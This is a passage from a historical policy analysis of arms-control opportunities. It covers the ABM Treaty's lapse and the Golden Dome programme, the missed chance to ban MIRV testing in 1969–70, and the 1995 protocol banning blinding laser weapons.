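| August 1998 | North Korea fires a three-stage rocket over Japan | 3 years 3 months |
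| July 1999 | A US law makes national missile defence official policy | 2 years 5 months |
| September 2000 | Bill Clinton leaves the decision to deploy to his successor | 1 year 3 months |
| May 2001 | George W. Bush calls for moving beyond the treaty | 7 months |

The Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a partly space-based shield against Soviet missiles, was the most prominent of these warnings, but for a long time it was a false one. Maurer finds that the programme's technology was too immature to justify testing or deployment, and the treaty was still in force when Reagan left office. A president's wish for a weapon is weak evidence that a limit is about to fail if the weapon is not ready to be built.

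The talks after 1993 were ambiguous too. According to the US government's commentary on the ABM Treaty, they dealt with the break-up of the Soviet Union and the line between ABM and other systems. Governments negotiate over details like these both when they mean to keep a treaty and when it has begun to obstruct their plans. The two sides signed texts in 1997 that never took effect.

The North Korean launch changed the argument in Washington. The rocket's third stage failed, but American intelligence had not expected it to have one. The following July, Clinton signed a law committing the United States to deploy a national defence against limited attack as soon as the technology allowed. That was hard to reconcile with the first article of the treaty. Unless Russia agreed to amend the treaty, the United States would eventually have to give up either the treaty or the planned defence.

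Clinton's officials asked Russia to agree to changes in the treaty that would permit a limited American system. Russia refused, and Clinton put off deployment. By then, two of the three attempts to hit a target in tests had missed. Maurer writes that many supporters of missile defence still believed the technology was ready, and their belief probably mattered more than the test record. From July 1999 a forecaster had good reason to expect the treaty to end, though the date still depended on an election.

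The United States had already used the argument about a smaller enemy for Sentinel, which was aimed at China. In 1972 it accepted a treaty that left it exposed to future Chinese missiles, because Congress would not pay for much more than the treaty allowed. In 1999 Congress wanted a missile defence, and Russia could not compete with the United States in building one.

The treaty lapsed on 13 June 2002. Days later, builders broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence site that the treaty would have forbidden, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* on the reference website Atomic Archive.

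### Stabiliser or relic?

Supporters of the treaty can point out that neither superpower built a nationwide defence in thirty years, which spared both the reaction McNamara had feared. In the 1980s many advocates of nuclear disarmament came to see the treaty as the basis for deep cuts, since a state can give up missiles more safely if its rival cannot shoot down the rest. The record on offensive weapons is weaker, because both sides added thousands of warheads after 1972. They did this mostly by putting several warheads on each missile, a technique that was expected to overwhelm defences, and they kept using it after agreeing to have almost no defences.

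The opposing case is that the treaty suited a contest between two superpowers but did not address the threat from a third country with a few missiles. Maurer adds that some of the Americans behind the treaty had always meant it to be temporary. They wanted to hold back Soviet defences while American research continued, and had insisted on the withdrawal clause so that the United States could later leave.

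The first years after 2002 seemed to support critics of the 1972 treaty. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed a treaty cutting deployed warheads only three weeks before the exit took effect, and a further agreement followed in 2010. But the United States built just 44 long-range interceptors at home, far too few to threaten Russia's deterrent, so McNamara's theory had hardly been tested. Russia did drop START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, the day after the exit. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. He had an interest in blaming Washington, but the designs give his claim some support, because a manoeuvring glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo are all ways to get past or around interceptors.

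The United States no longer wanted the treaty, but the other two conditions for an open window still held. Both countries could have obeyed the treaty and checked on each other, and Russia still wanted it.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile defence that would go well beyond the limited system of 2002 by defending against any enemy, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is to include space-based interceptors, which are satellites that ram missiles whose engines are still burning. The ABM Treaty would have forbidden testing these interceptors as well as deploying them.

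The plans have since become more modest. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it would give priority to defending against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to link up existing defences by 2028 and add newer technologies by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that did everything in Trump's order. The two figures are for different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design.

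Twelve companies have passed ground tests in a prize contest for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Funding is less certain. *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reported Guetlein's warning in August, and in September the Senate majority leader indicated that the programme was unlikely to get an extra $18 billion. In mid-November its deputy director told reporters that the programme was still moving forward on money it had already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

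Cheaper rockets have removed one old obstacle to putting interceptors in orbit, but Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) calculate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat. It would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the United States would have to keep replacing satellites as they fell out of orbit. They judge that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures, as McNamara had expected the Soviet Union to do.

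Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. Russia announced tests of its nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo that October, and China has been filling large new fields of missile silos. These projects predate Golden Dome. Putin unveiled the Russian weapons in 2018, and outside analysts had found the Chinese silos by 2021. But a defence on the scale of Trump's order would give both countries a further reason to expand their arsenals, and no treaty has capped Russia's long-range warheads since New START expired in February 2026.

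## Multiple-warhead missiles: the limit missed in 1969 and 1970

Missile-defence radars were too large to hide, so the United States and the Soviet Union could still agree on a limit after they had started building. They had less time to limit multiple-warhead missiles, because a missile with ten warheads can sit in the same kind of silo as a missile with one, and the two look the same in satellite images. The United States first flight-tested a MIRV, a missile whose warheads each have their own target, in August 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. In the meantime, senators, scientists and some of the government's own officials called for a ban on testing, and a congressional committee warned that it would soon be too late.

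### How a MIRV works and why it favours striking first

The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each, but by the early 1960s engineers could fit several. The earliest version, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), dropped its warheads in a cluster on a single target. A MIRV carries its warheads on a small final stage, often called a bus, which adjusts its course between releases to send each warhead to a different target.

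A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held hearings on multiple-warhead missiles in the summer of 1969. Its account, *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), describes the American plans. The air force would convert about half of its Minuteman missiles to the Minuteman III, which carries three warheads. The navy would refit most of its Polaris submarines to carry Poseidon, a new MIRVed missile. Cost estimates ranged from $10 billion to $20 billion.

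Putting several warheads on a missile lets an attacker destroy more silos with each missile it fires. Suppose two countries have 600 identical missiles each, and an attacker aims two warheads at every silo it wants to destroy. If each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of success, both will fail 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the attacker destroys 91 per cent of the silos it targets.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Silos targeted | Victim's missiles left | Attacker's missiles left | Missiles destroyed per missile fired |
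|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 300 | 327 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 400 | 600 | 54 | 200 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 120 | 600 | 54 | 480 | 4.6 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up its whole force and leaves the victim with more than half of its own. With three warheads per missile, the attacker comes out well ahead. Both countries can make this calculation, so each has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

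The result depends on accuracy. If each warhead had only a 20 per cent chance of destroying a silo, the attacker with three warheads per missile would fire 400 missiles to destroy 216. The Pentagon therefore argued that Poseidon, which was not accurate enough to threaten silos, could not provoke anyone. Submarines at sea would also survive an attack on silos. Senator Edmund Muskie expected the nuclear stalemate to survive MIRVs because each side could match any weapon the other developed. He worried more about how MIRVs would affect arms control.

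But accuracy improved. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) reports that Western strategists thought these missiles could destroy 65 to 80 per cent of American silos, with two warheads aimed at each, and leave more than 1,000 warheads in reserve.

### Two years of testing

| Date | Event |
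|---|---|
| 16 August 1968 | First American MIRV flight test |
| 20–21 August 1968 | Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia, which postpones arms talks |
| April 1969 | Senator Edward Brooke calls for a moratorium on testing |
| June 1969 | US officials debate the "Stop Where We Are" proposal |
| October 1969 | House subcommittee warns of a "point of no return" |
| November 1969 | Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) open in Helsinki |
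| April 1970 | Both sides make offers on MIRVs in Vienna |
| Summer 1970 | American development tests end |
| 1970 | American deployment begins |
| May 1972 | SALT I caps missile launchers but not warheads |
| 1973–74 | Soviet MIRV tests, then deployment |

President Lyndon Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965. Kieninger finds that by 1968 Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to ban MIRVs, but they kept the idea out of their plans for arms talks to avoid provoking the military. Their instructions still left room for a ban, since the delegation was to refer any Soviet proposal to halt testing to Washington for a decision. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on SALT, later argued that Johnson and Rusk would have gone on to propose a complete ban if Czechoslovakia had not been invaded.

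After Richard Nixon won the election that November, the outgoing defence secretary, Clark Clifford, predicted that a new administration could need a year to get back to the same point. The talks opened twelve months later.

The United States kept testing in the meantime. By June 1969 it had carried out seven MIRV tests of Minuteman missiles and scheduled 21 more over the following year. If the tests were evenly spaced, about 16 of the 28 would have been complete when the talks opened, and 24 or 25 by the time either side made an offer on MIRVs.

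Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, asked Nixon in April 1969 to propose an immediate moratorium. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that this would limit his options. But Muskie and forty other senators supported Brooke, and in October Muskie suggested that, as a first step, the United States unilaterally suspend its tests for six months and after that resume only if the Soviet Union tested. His speech is reprinted in *Importance of Arms Limitation Negotiations* (Mondale and Muskie, 1969). Muskie saw little risk because the United States could finish developing its MIRV much faster than the Soviet Union could build a large missile defence.

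Inside the government, Gerard Smith proposed a wider freeze called "Stop Where We Are". Smith ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was to lead the American delegation at SALT. Both sides would stop adding missile launchers and missile defences, and would stop testing new types of missile and warhead. *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records the debate among officials on 19 June 1969. Smith's agency calculated that 79 per cent of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the freeze, and Smith believed that only 44 per cent would survive without an agreement.

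A CIA official said that a complete freeze would be the easiest option to verify, since any new activity would look suspicious. But Laurence Lynn, of Kissinger's staff, pointed out that Soviet engineers might find a fault in a missile, test a repair and improve the missile's accuracy in the process. The United States would then have to decide whether this was cheating, and could not respond with its own tests without breaking the agreement.

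Nixon called the freeze "a gimmick" with some propaganda value, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from the same month. But he asked, "Why not stop testing for a year?" General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that the United States could not yet be satisfied with its MIRVs, while the Soviet Union might be satisfied with its multiple warheads.

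The Pentagon was less united than this exchange suggests. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to the President's Assistant*, Laird told Kissinger that pausing multiple-warhead tests and new missile deployments during the talks could be useful because it would keep a later ban possible. Kieninger writes that by September Laird had come out against a ban.

### The forecast of October 1969

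The House subcommittee published its report on 9 October 1969. It feared that the two countries would soon reach a "point of no return", for the following reasons:

1. Each side could watch the other's flight tests from outside.
2. Neither could see how many warheads a deployed missile carried. A silo might hold one warhead or more than a dozen.
3. Only inspectors who looked under the missile's shielding could find out. The Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse them, and even the United States might be reluctant.
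4. Once one side had tested the weapon enough to rely on it, the other would have to assume that it was deploying it, and would react.
5. A ban therefore had to stop the tests before either side reached that stage.

Flight testing was thus the last observable stage for MIRVs. The subcommittee found no firm evidence that either side had completed it. The Defense Department expected its own development tests to end in June 1970. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, testified that he knew of nobody in the intelligence agencies who believed Soviet testing was complete. The subcommittee concluded that "a very limited period" remained and urged the administration to give a MIRV freeze high priority at SALT.

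Witnesses had warned the subcommittee that the Soviet Union might cheat by releasing only one warhead during a MIRV test, launching from deep inside the country where American sensors would miss part of the flight, or testing inside clouds of chaff to confuse radars. The subcommittee therefore wanted additional agreements on how each side conducted missile tests. Most witnesses also wanted to ban MRV tests, because American analysts could not agree on what the Soviet Union was already testing.

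Laird (1969), in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, had described one of these tests that April. A large SS-9 missile with three re-entry vehicles came down in the Pacific between four Soviet ships, with an American destroyer watching from among them. Some officials thought the three warheads were in effect a MIRV. They were in fact only a forerunner, according to the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*

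The subcommittee's deadline was about right for the American programme, if slightly late. Development tests ended in the summer of 1970, and the air force began deploying the Minuteman III that year, though Kieninger dates the first deployments to 1971 or 1972. Even before the tests ended, Spiers (1970) judged in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum of 13 March, that the United States could deploy its MIRVs with confidence without further tests. The memorandum came five months after the House report and a month before either side made an offer.

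Soviet testing was much further behind. Spiers thought it had not gone too far for a flight-test ban to work, although the Defense Department disagreed. But he thought Soviet leaders might refuse a ban that stopped them from catching up, which he called a problem of negotiability rather than verification, at least for the United States.

The subcommittee had treated the point of no return as a single deadline that would pass as soon as either side was ready, but Spiers's memorandum implies two. From the spring of 1970, a test ban could no longer assure the Soviet Union that the United States was not deploying MIRVs, but it could still assure the United States that the Soviet Union was not deploying them.

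Americans then underestimated how much time remained to prevent a Soviet MIRV. On 1 December 1970 a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy, a lawyer and former diplomat, warned that what might be the last chance to do so was "rapidly slipping away". It believed Soviet MIRV testing had begun and the United States had only weeks or months to act. The intelligence agencies thought a new Soviet warhead might be deployable within a year. Kissinger (1970) replied to the committee that deployment might already have started.

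But Kieninger dates the first Soviet MIRV tests to the summer of 1973 and deployment to 1974, so the United States could probably have verified Soviet compliance with a test ban for at least two years after McCloy's warning. Kissinger cited the supposed Soviet progress as one reason to doubt that a ban was worth pursuing. So a forecast that a window is about to close can discourage negotiators as well as hurry them.

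### The Joint Chiefs' objections

The Joint Chiefs had opposed a moratorium from the start. Wheeler (1969) set out their case to Laird on 1 August in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, responding to Smith's proposal that both sides suspend MIRV and MRV tests if the Soviet Union began no new missile launchers. The main military issue behind the dispute was the Soviet build-up. Soviet land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I years, while the United States had added none since 1967, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

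| Wheeler's objection | Evidence and replies |
|---|---|
| Limiting technology is neither desirable nor feasible, and would rule out hedges against cheating. | Smith answered that arms control always limits technology, and cited the 1963 test ban. |
| The United States could detect ordinary full-range tests but was less sure of other methods, and had little hope of counting deployed MIRVs. | The House subcommittee largely agreed, and wanted rules for missile tests to reduce the doubt. |
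| A moratorium relies on trust. The Soviet Union ended the pause in nuclear testing without warning in 1961 and conducted 113 tests within a year. | Smith recalled that the United States had been the first to declare itself free to resume. |
| The United States needed MIRVs to get through Soviet defences. | The ABM Treaty removed most of this need in 1972. |
| It also needed them to cover more Soviet targets, including some 300 launchers under construction that the moratorium would not stop. | The Soviet build-up continued, as Wheeler expected. |
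| The fair price for a halt to Soviet launchers was a halt to American launchers, not to MIRV tests. | The United States was not adding launchers, so this would have cost it little. |
| The moratorium would stop tests of the Polaris A3, the main American submarine missile. | This was true, because the A3 carried a cluster of warheads and the moratorium covered MRVs. |
| It would prejudge the talks, let the Soviet Union delay them, and might harden into a treaty that the Senate had never approved. | A time limit, such as Muskie's six months, would have reduced these risks. |
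| If Soviet leaders thought that American tests had already proved the MIRV, they would be suspicious of an offer to stop. | Spiers raised a similar concern seven months later. |

Wheeler added that a final agreement much narrower than the moratorium would look like a failure, and that nobody should accept a test moratorium before considering whether it would lead to a ban on deployment.

Wheeler and the House subcommittee agreed on the most important technical points, which were that the United States could see ordinary flight tests but could not count deployed warheads. The subcommittee concluded that testing had to stop soon, while Wheeler thought these points made a ban too risky.

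Meyer's test compares the danger of cheating under an agreement with the danger of having no agreement. Wheeler listed the risks of a moratorium at length but left out the second danger, because he did not discuss what Soviet MIRVs could do to American silos. Smith's agency had estimated that June that the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads to each SS-9 by 1978, which would let 400 missiles send 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minuteman force.

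Wheeler's point about Soviet targets was harder to answer. MIRVs let the United States match a growing Soviet force without building more missiles, and a test ban would have removed that option while leaving the 300 launchers in place. His point about Soviet suspicion also grew stronger with each successful American test. Delay made a moratorium less attractive to Moscow, so opponents could weaken the case for a ban by waiting.

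### Why the offers of April 1970 did not meet

Washington had no agreed position a few weeks before the talks resumed in Vienna. *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, issued in late March 1970, asked officials to prepare four options, only one of which banned MIRVs. Congress wanted more. In April the Senate voted 72–6 for a resolution by Brooke that called for an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. Later that month the two delegations made these offers:

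| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each side proposed to ban the activity that the other still needed. The United States had almost finished testing MIRVs and proposed a ban on testing, which would have let it keep making and storing them while the Soviet Union could never perfect one. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production, which would have left it time to catch up on testing. Nobody could verify a production ban without inspectors. Smith later called the mismatch "ingenious and disingenuous" and wrote that cynics might suspect the two governments of secretly cooperating to keep a weapon they publicly offered to give up.

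After the Soviet delegation repeated its proposal in November 1970, McCloy's committee suggested combining the offers by adding a flight-test ban to the Soviet one and dropping the demand for inspectors. The committee had already concluded that inspectors would do little to increase confidence in Soviet compliance, and it pointed out that the United States had never proposed a test ban without them. Kissinger replied that Soviet negotiators had been "extremely coy" when Americans sounded them out, and had given no sign that the offer was more than a formality.

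By that stage, Soviet leaders would probably have been hard to persuade to accept the combination. The committee saw an advantage in a test ban freezing Soviet MIRVs at a primitive level compared with American ones. The United States would have had to promise not to deploy its own, but the Soviet Union could not have checked from outside the country whether it kept that promise. A ban on the same terms would have been more balanced in early 1969, when the United States had flown only a few tests.

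### Why the United States did not offer more

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead in technology, and demanded inspections because the Soviet Union would refuse them. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line". Krepon reaches a similar conclusion in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). He thinks that verification played a part but was hardly decisive, and that hard-liners in both capitals wanted the freedom to build MIRVs.

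The record supports them on the American side. McCloy's committee and the State Department advised that outside monitoring would suffice. If verification had been the main obstacle, that advice should have produced an offer without inspectors, but no such offer came. Some of the doubts about monitoring were still sincere, since the Joint Chiefs had expressed theirs in secret to colleagues who already knew the intelligence.

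The administration's usual public reason for MIRVs was that American warheads had to get through Soviet missile defences. Many observers therefore expected that a ban on such defences would lead to a ban on MIRVs. In 1972 the ABM Treaty limited the Soviet Union to defending two small areas, but American deployment of MIRVs continued. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, still gave this reason in March 1974, when he told a Senate committee that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defence.

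The ABM Treaty limited the defences that MIRVs were officially meant to counter, but it left another reason for building them, which was to hit many scattered targets. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had told the Senate in 1969 that this was their purpose, and that simple clusters of warheads were enough to counter defences. A later history by Ronald Tammen traces the Minuteman MIRV to a search for cheaper target coverage in 1962–63. A forecaster who took the official reason at face value would have expected the treaty to restrain MIRVs far more than it did.

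William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, agreed that the refusal to ban MIRVs was the key decision of SALT I and had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defence, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. Krepon replies that Nixon was willing to offend hawks on other matters, including relations with China and nationwide missile defence.

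The comparison with missile defence is slightly unfair to Hyland, because the Pentagon would have fought much harder to keep MIRVs. It accepted a strict limit on defences partly because Congress was unlikely to pay for many sites. MIRVs worked and were relatively cheap, and Laird later described them as the only feasible response to the Soviet build-up when much of Congress was hostile to military spending. Still, the Senate's 72–6 vote suggests that a president who wanted a ban would have had political support.

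Hyland's doubt about the Soviet Union is harder to assess, because nobody made the offer. Nixon had predicted in June 1969 that Soviet negotiators would ask for limits on flight tests. But they did not mention MIRVs in Helsinki, and their offer in Vienna did not restrict testing. Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress and public opinion to make the Americans raise the subject. A government that wanted its own MIRVs would also be expected to stay silent. The United States failed to find out whether a ban was possible in 1969, and the answer remains uncertain.

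After agreeing on a tentative follow-up to SALT I in November 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Krepon replies that Kissinger and every other key participant knew full well what would happen. The documents support Krepon. Kissinger had received the estimate of 3,200 accurate Soviet warheads in June 1969 and chaired the meeting that discussed how many American missiles would survive.

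If anything, the warnings were too mild. Spiers expected the Soviet Union to have at most 4,600 warheads by the end of the 1970s if nothing restrained it. It had 5,630 on land-based missiles alone by 1980.

### What states could still limit afterwards

By 1973 Kissinger wanted to limit Soviet MIRVs, but the United States had little left to trade. That May he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had already deployed. Brezhnev flatly refused. In August, Kissinger privately called the American position on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed to limit each side to 1,320 launchers for MIRVed missiles.

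The SALT II treaty of 1979 made it possible to count MIRVed missiles without looking inside silos. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it carried. The treaty allowed each side 1,200 MIRVed ballistic missiles, no more than 820 of them on land, and also limited how many warheads each type could carry. The House subcommittee had heard suggestions for using silo size or payload as a substitute for counting warheads, but had not considered this counting rule. Flight tests were still the last observable stage, but they now helped to verify a limit on deployment.

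However, the rule worked only with a high ceiling. A country with MIRVs on its main missiles would have had to scrap entire types of missile to comply with a ban, and neither government was willing to do that in 1979. The US Senate never approved SALT II, although both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

In the START I treaty of 1991, the two countries agreed to inspections to check how many warheads a deployed missile carried. The House subcommittee had thought such an agreement very unlikely. START II, which George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on all land-based missiles. The US Senate approved it in 1996 and the Russian parliament in 2000, but Russia attached conditions tying it to the ABM Treaty. START II never took effect, and Russia abandoned it when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

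The subcommittee was therefore right that the two countries were about to lose the chance of a simple ban that each could check from outside the other's territory. It was too pessimistic about later limits, though these came only after the two countries had built thousands more warheads, and START II also depended on the end of the Cold War. A forecaster in 1970 could have predicted from the testing schedule that the chance of a test ban would be lost, but could hardly have predicted the political changes that later made inspections acceptable.

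The United States decided in 2010 to put a single warhead on each of its land-based missiles, and finished the change in 2014. Russia kept its MIRVs. China has also deployed MIRVs, and India flight-tested a missile with them in March 2024, so the United States and Russia could no longer settle the matter between themselves.

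## Blinding lasers: banned in 1995 before they were fielded

On 31 August 1995 the US Army ordered fifty laser weapons that could destroy a retina from 900 metres away. Six weeks later the United States and 43 other countries adopted a ban on using or transferring lasers designed to blind people. American MIRVs had been about as close to production when the superpowers made their offers to ban them in April 1970, but no ban followed. Imminent production therefore doesn't by itself rule out a limit.

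### What the weapons did

The lens of the eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, making it about 100,000 times more intense. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) explains that even a low-energy laser can therefore burn the retina or burst its blood vessels, and that doctors cannot repair the damage. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more light. Goggles can block one known wavelength, but engineers can build a laser that fires at several wavelengths.

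The weapon the army ordered, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), weighed 42 pounds (19 kilograms) and fitted onto an M-16 rifle. Officially, its targets were gun sights, night-vision equipment and other optical devices. But if a soldier aimed it at someone using binoculars, the beam would pass through the glass and burn that person's eyes. The army's lawyers had acknowledged this in 1994, writing that within 1,000 metres the laser "may cause permanent eye injury to the operator, including blindness".

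Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) made that legal review public in May and identified ten American programmes, about half of them dormant. Stingray, mounted on an armoured vehicle, swept the battlefield with a weak beam until a lens reflected some of it back, then fired a stronger one. The army sent two Stingrays to the Gulf War but did not use them. Saber 203 fitted into a grenade launcher and was meant only to dazzle. Special forces already had a few examples of Dazer, a rifle-like laser that the Pentagon told Congress "can blind and is operational in very limited quantities".

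China was further along in selling such weapons. In spring 1995 the state arms company Norinco showed a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco advertised it in a sales leaflet as a way to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The company gave its range as two to three kilometres for injuring the naked eye and ten kilometres for temporary flash blindness.

No army had yet issued blinding lasers in significant numbers. Britain had put a laser called the Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrawn it. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) calls the Dazzle Sight the only blinding laser any state had deployed.

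### From science fiction to a draft treaty

Louise Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which led much of the campaign for a ban. She traces the campaign to a 1986 Red Cross conference, where Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution treating the use of lasers against people as illegal. A few states that wanted the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden then raised the matter at the United Nations, also without success.

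In a 1988 opinion, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, US Army lawyers cited these failures as evidence that laser weapons were lawful. They reasoned that nobody would need a new rule if existing law already forbade the weapons. A proposal that comes too early can therefore give opponents an argument against the next one.

Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC collected evidence at four meetings of experts, including eye specialists, psychiatrists, laser engineers and lawyers. The third meeting compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban said it was better to be blinded than killed. Peters (1996) answers in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Armies also planned to use lasers alongside lethal weapons,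 since a blinded soldier is easier to shoot.

Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the fourth meeting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but most wanted a new rule in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that its members consider excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Each type of weapon has its own protocol, so members can add a new one without renegotiating the rest.

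In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly because of public anger about landmines. Sweden pressed hard for the agenda to leave room for new protocols, which created an opportunity to add one on lasers. By January 1995, 25 states supported a laser protocol and only the United States openly opposed it. But the conference was likely to require consensus, which would let a single opponent block the protocol.

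### August and September 1995

The army decided in June to buy the LCMS even though the Pentagon was reviewing its policy on lasers. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged the defence secretary, William Perry, to support a ban. On 31 August, the army gave Lockheed Sanders a $16.8 million contract for 50 weapons and 25 low-power versions for training. The army wanted about 2,500 in all, at a cost of $275 million.

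The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them. "Unenhanced" vision meant sight with the naked eye, glasses or contact lenses. The announcement did not formally contradict the contract, because the army had always said that the LCMS was for use against optics. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's staff had chosen the words to protect every existing programme. It was wrong about the most important one, the LCMS, which the Pentagon cancelled on 5 October while delegates in Vienna were settling the text of the protocol.

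Public pressure contributed to the reversal. Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report of May, the press coverage that followed and the ICRC's own lobbying with prompting the Pentagon's review. Senator Patrick Leahy and two congressmen, Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums, had been writing to the administration since December. President Bill Clinton had replied in February that talks on lasers would distract from landmines. Peters points out that this was a weak excuse, because all three legislators were leading campaigners against landmines.

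Perry also found that few senior officers thought blinding either useful or appropriate. His deputy under-secretary, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers over two decades without fully fielding one. The lasers needed a clear line of sight, their users could not easily tell whether they had hit anything, and long-range precision weapons could do most of the same jobs. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that in Somalia that January, the American commander, Anthony Zinni, had forbidden his troops to dazzle people with the lasers they had brought.

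The Chinese sales leaflet gave the Pentagon another reason. American forces relied heavily on optical equipment, and the Marine Corps had warned that its troops risked permanent blindness whenever they looked through binoculars at an enemy with lasers. The ICRC's experts had predicted in 1991 that rich countries would keep the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. This fits Canfil's argument that states give up a weapon in advance only when they suspect their lead will be short.

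Pressure from Congress probably explains the timing better than the decision. In 1969, forty senators backed a pause in MIRV tests, but the administration went ahead with the tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed that proposal point by point, whereas in 1995 their chairman, John Shalikashvili, personally agreed to a ban on blinding lasers.

### What the protocol bans and what it leaves out

The CCW's members adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995. It has four substantive articles:

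| Article | Rule | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States may not use a laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, whether blinding is its only purpose in combat or one of several. They may not transfer such weapons to anyone. | Research, production and stockpiling; weapons designed only to dazzle |
| 2 | States must take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people permanently with any laser system. | A general ban on blinding as a method of warfare |
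| 3 | The ban does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate military use. | Accidents with range-finders; lasers used against optical equipment |
| 4 | Permanent blindness means irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 (seeing at 20 feet what others see at 200). | Loss of part of the field of vision |

Negotiators accepted most of these gaps to win particular delegations' consent. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder would face a war crimes charge. Germany replied that governments should worry more about their soldiers becoming victims. The delegates placed the duty in Article 2 on states instead of on individual soldiers. A small group worked out the final wording on the evening of 3 October and presented it two days later.

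Ten states wanted to prohibit production as well. Four objected that a production ban would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that it would require intrusive inspections. The conference adopted Austria's proposal to ban transfers, although several delegations had to ask their capitals for new instructions. Austria also suggested a procedure for settling disputes about compliance, but the conference ran out of time for it.

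The American delegation said that "specifically designed" covered any weapon that had blinding as one of its functions, but the French took it to mean that blinding had to be the only function. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American interpretation into Article 1. Without that wording, a state could have given a blinding laser some minor second use and called it legal, much as Germany had added splinters to its gas shells in 1914.

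The exemption for optical equipment is still open to dispute. Arkin reads it as leaving people who use binoculars or gun sights unprotected. Doswald-Beck and Peters answer that a laser does nothing to binoculars, so blinding the person behind them must be the purpose of the attack rather than a side effect. Their reading fits the words "incidental or collateral" better, but the protocol provides no court or committee to settle the question.

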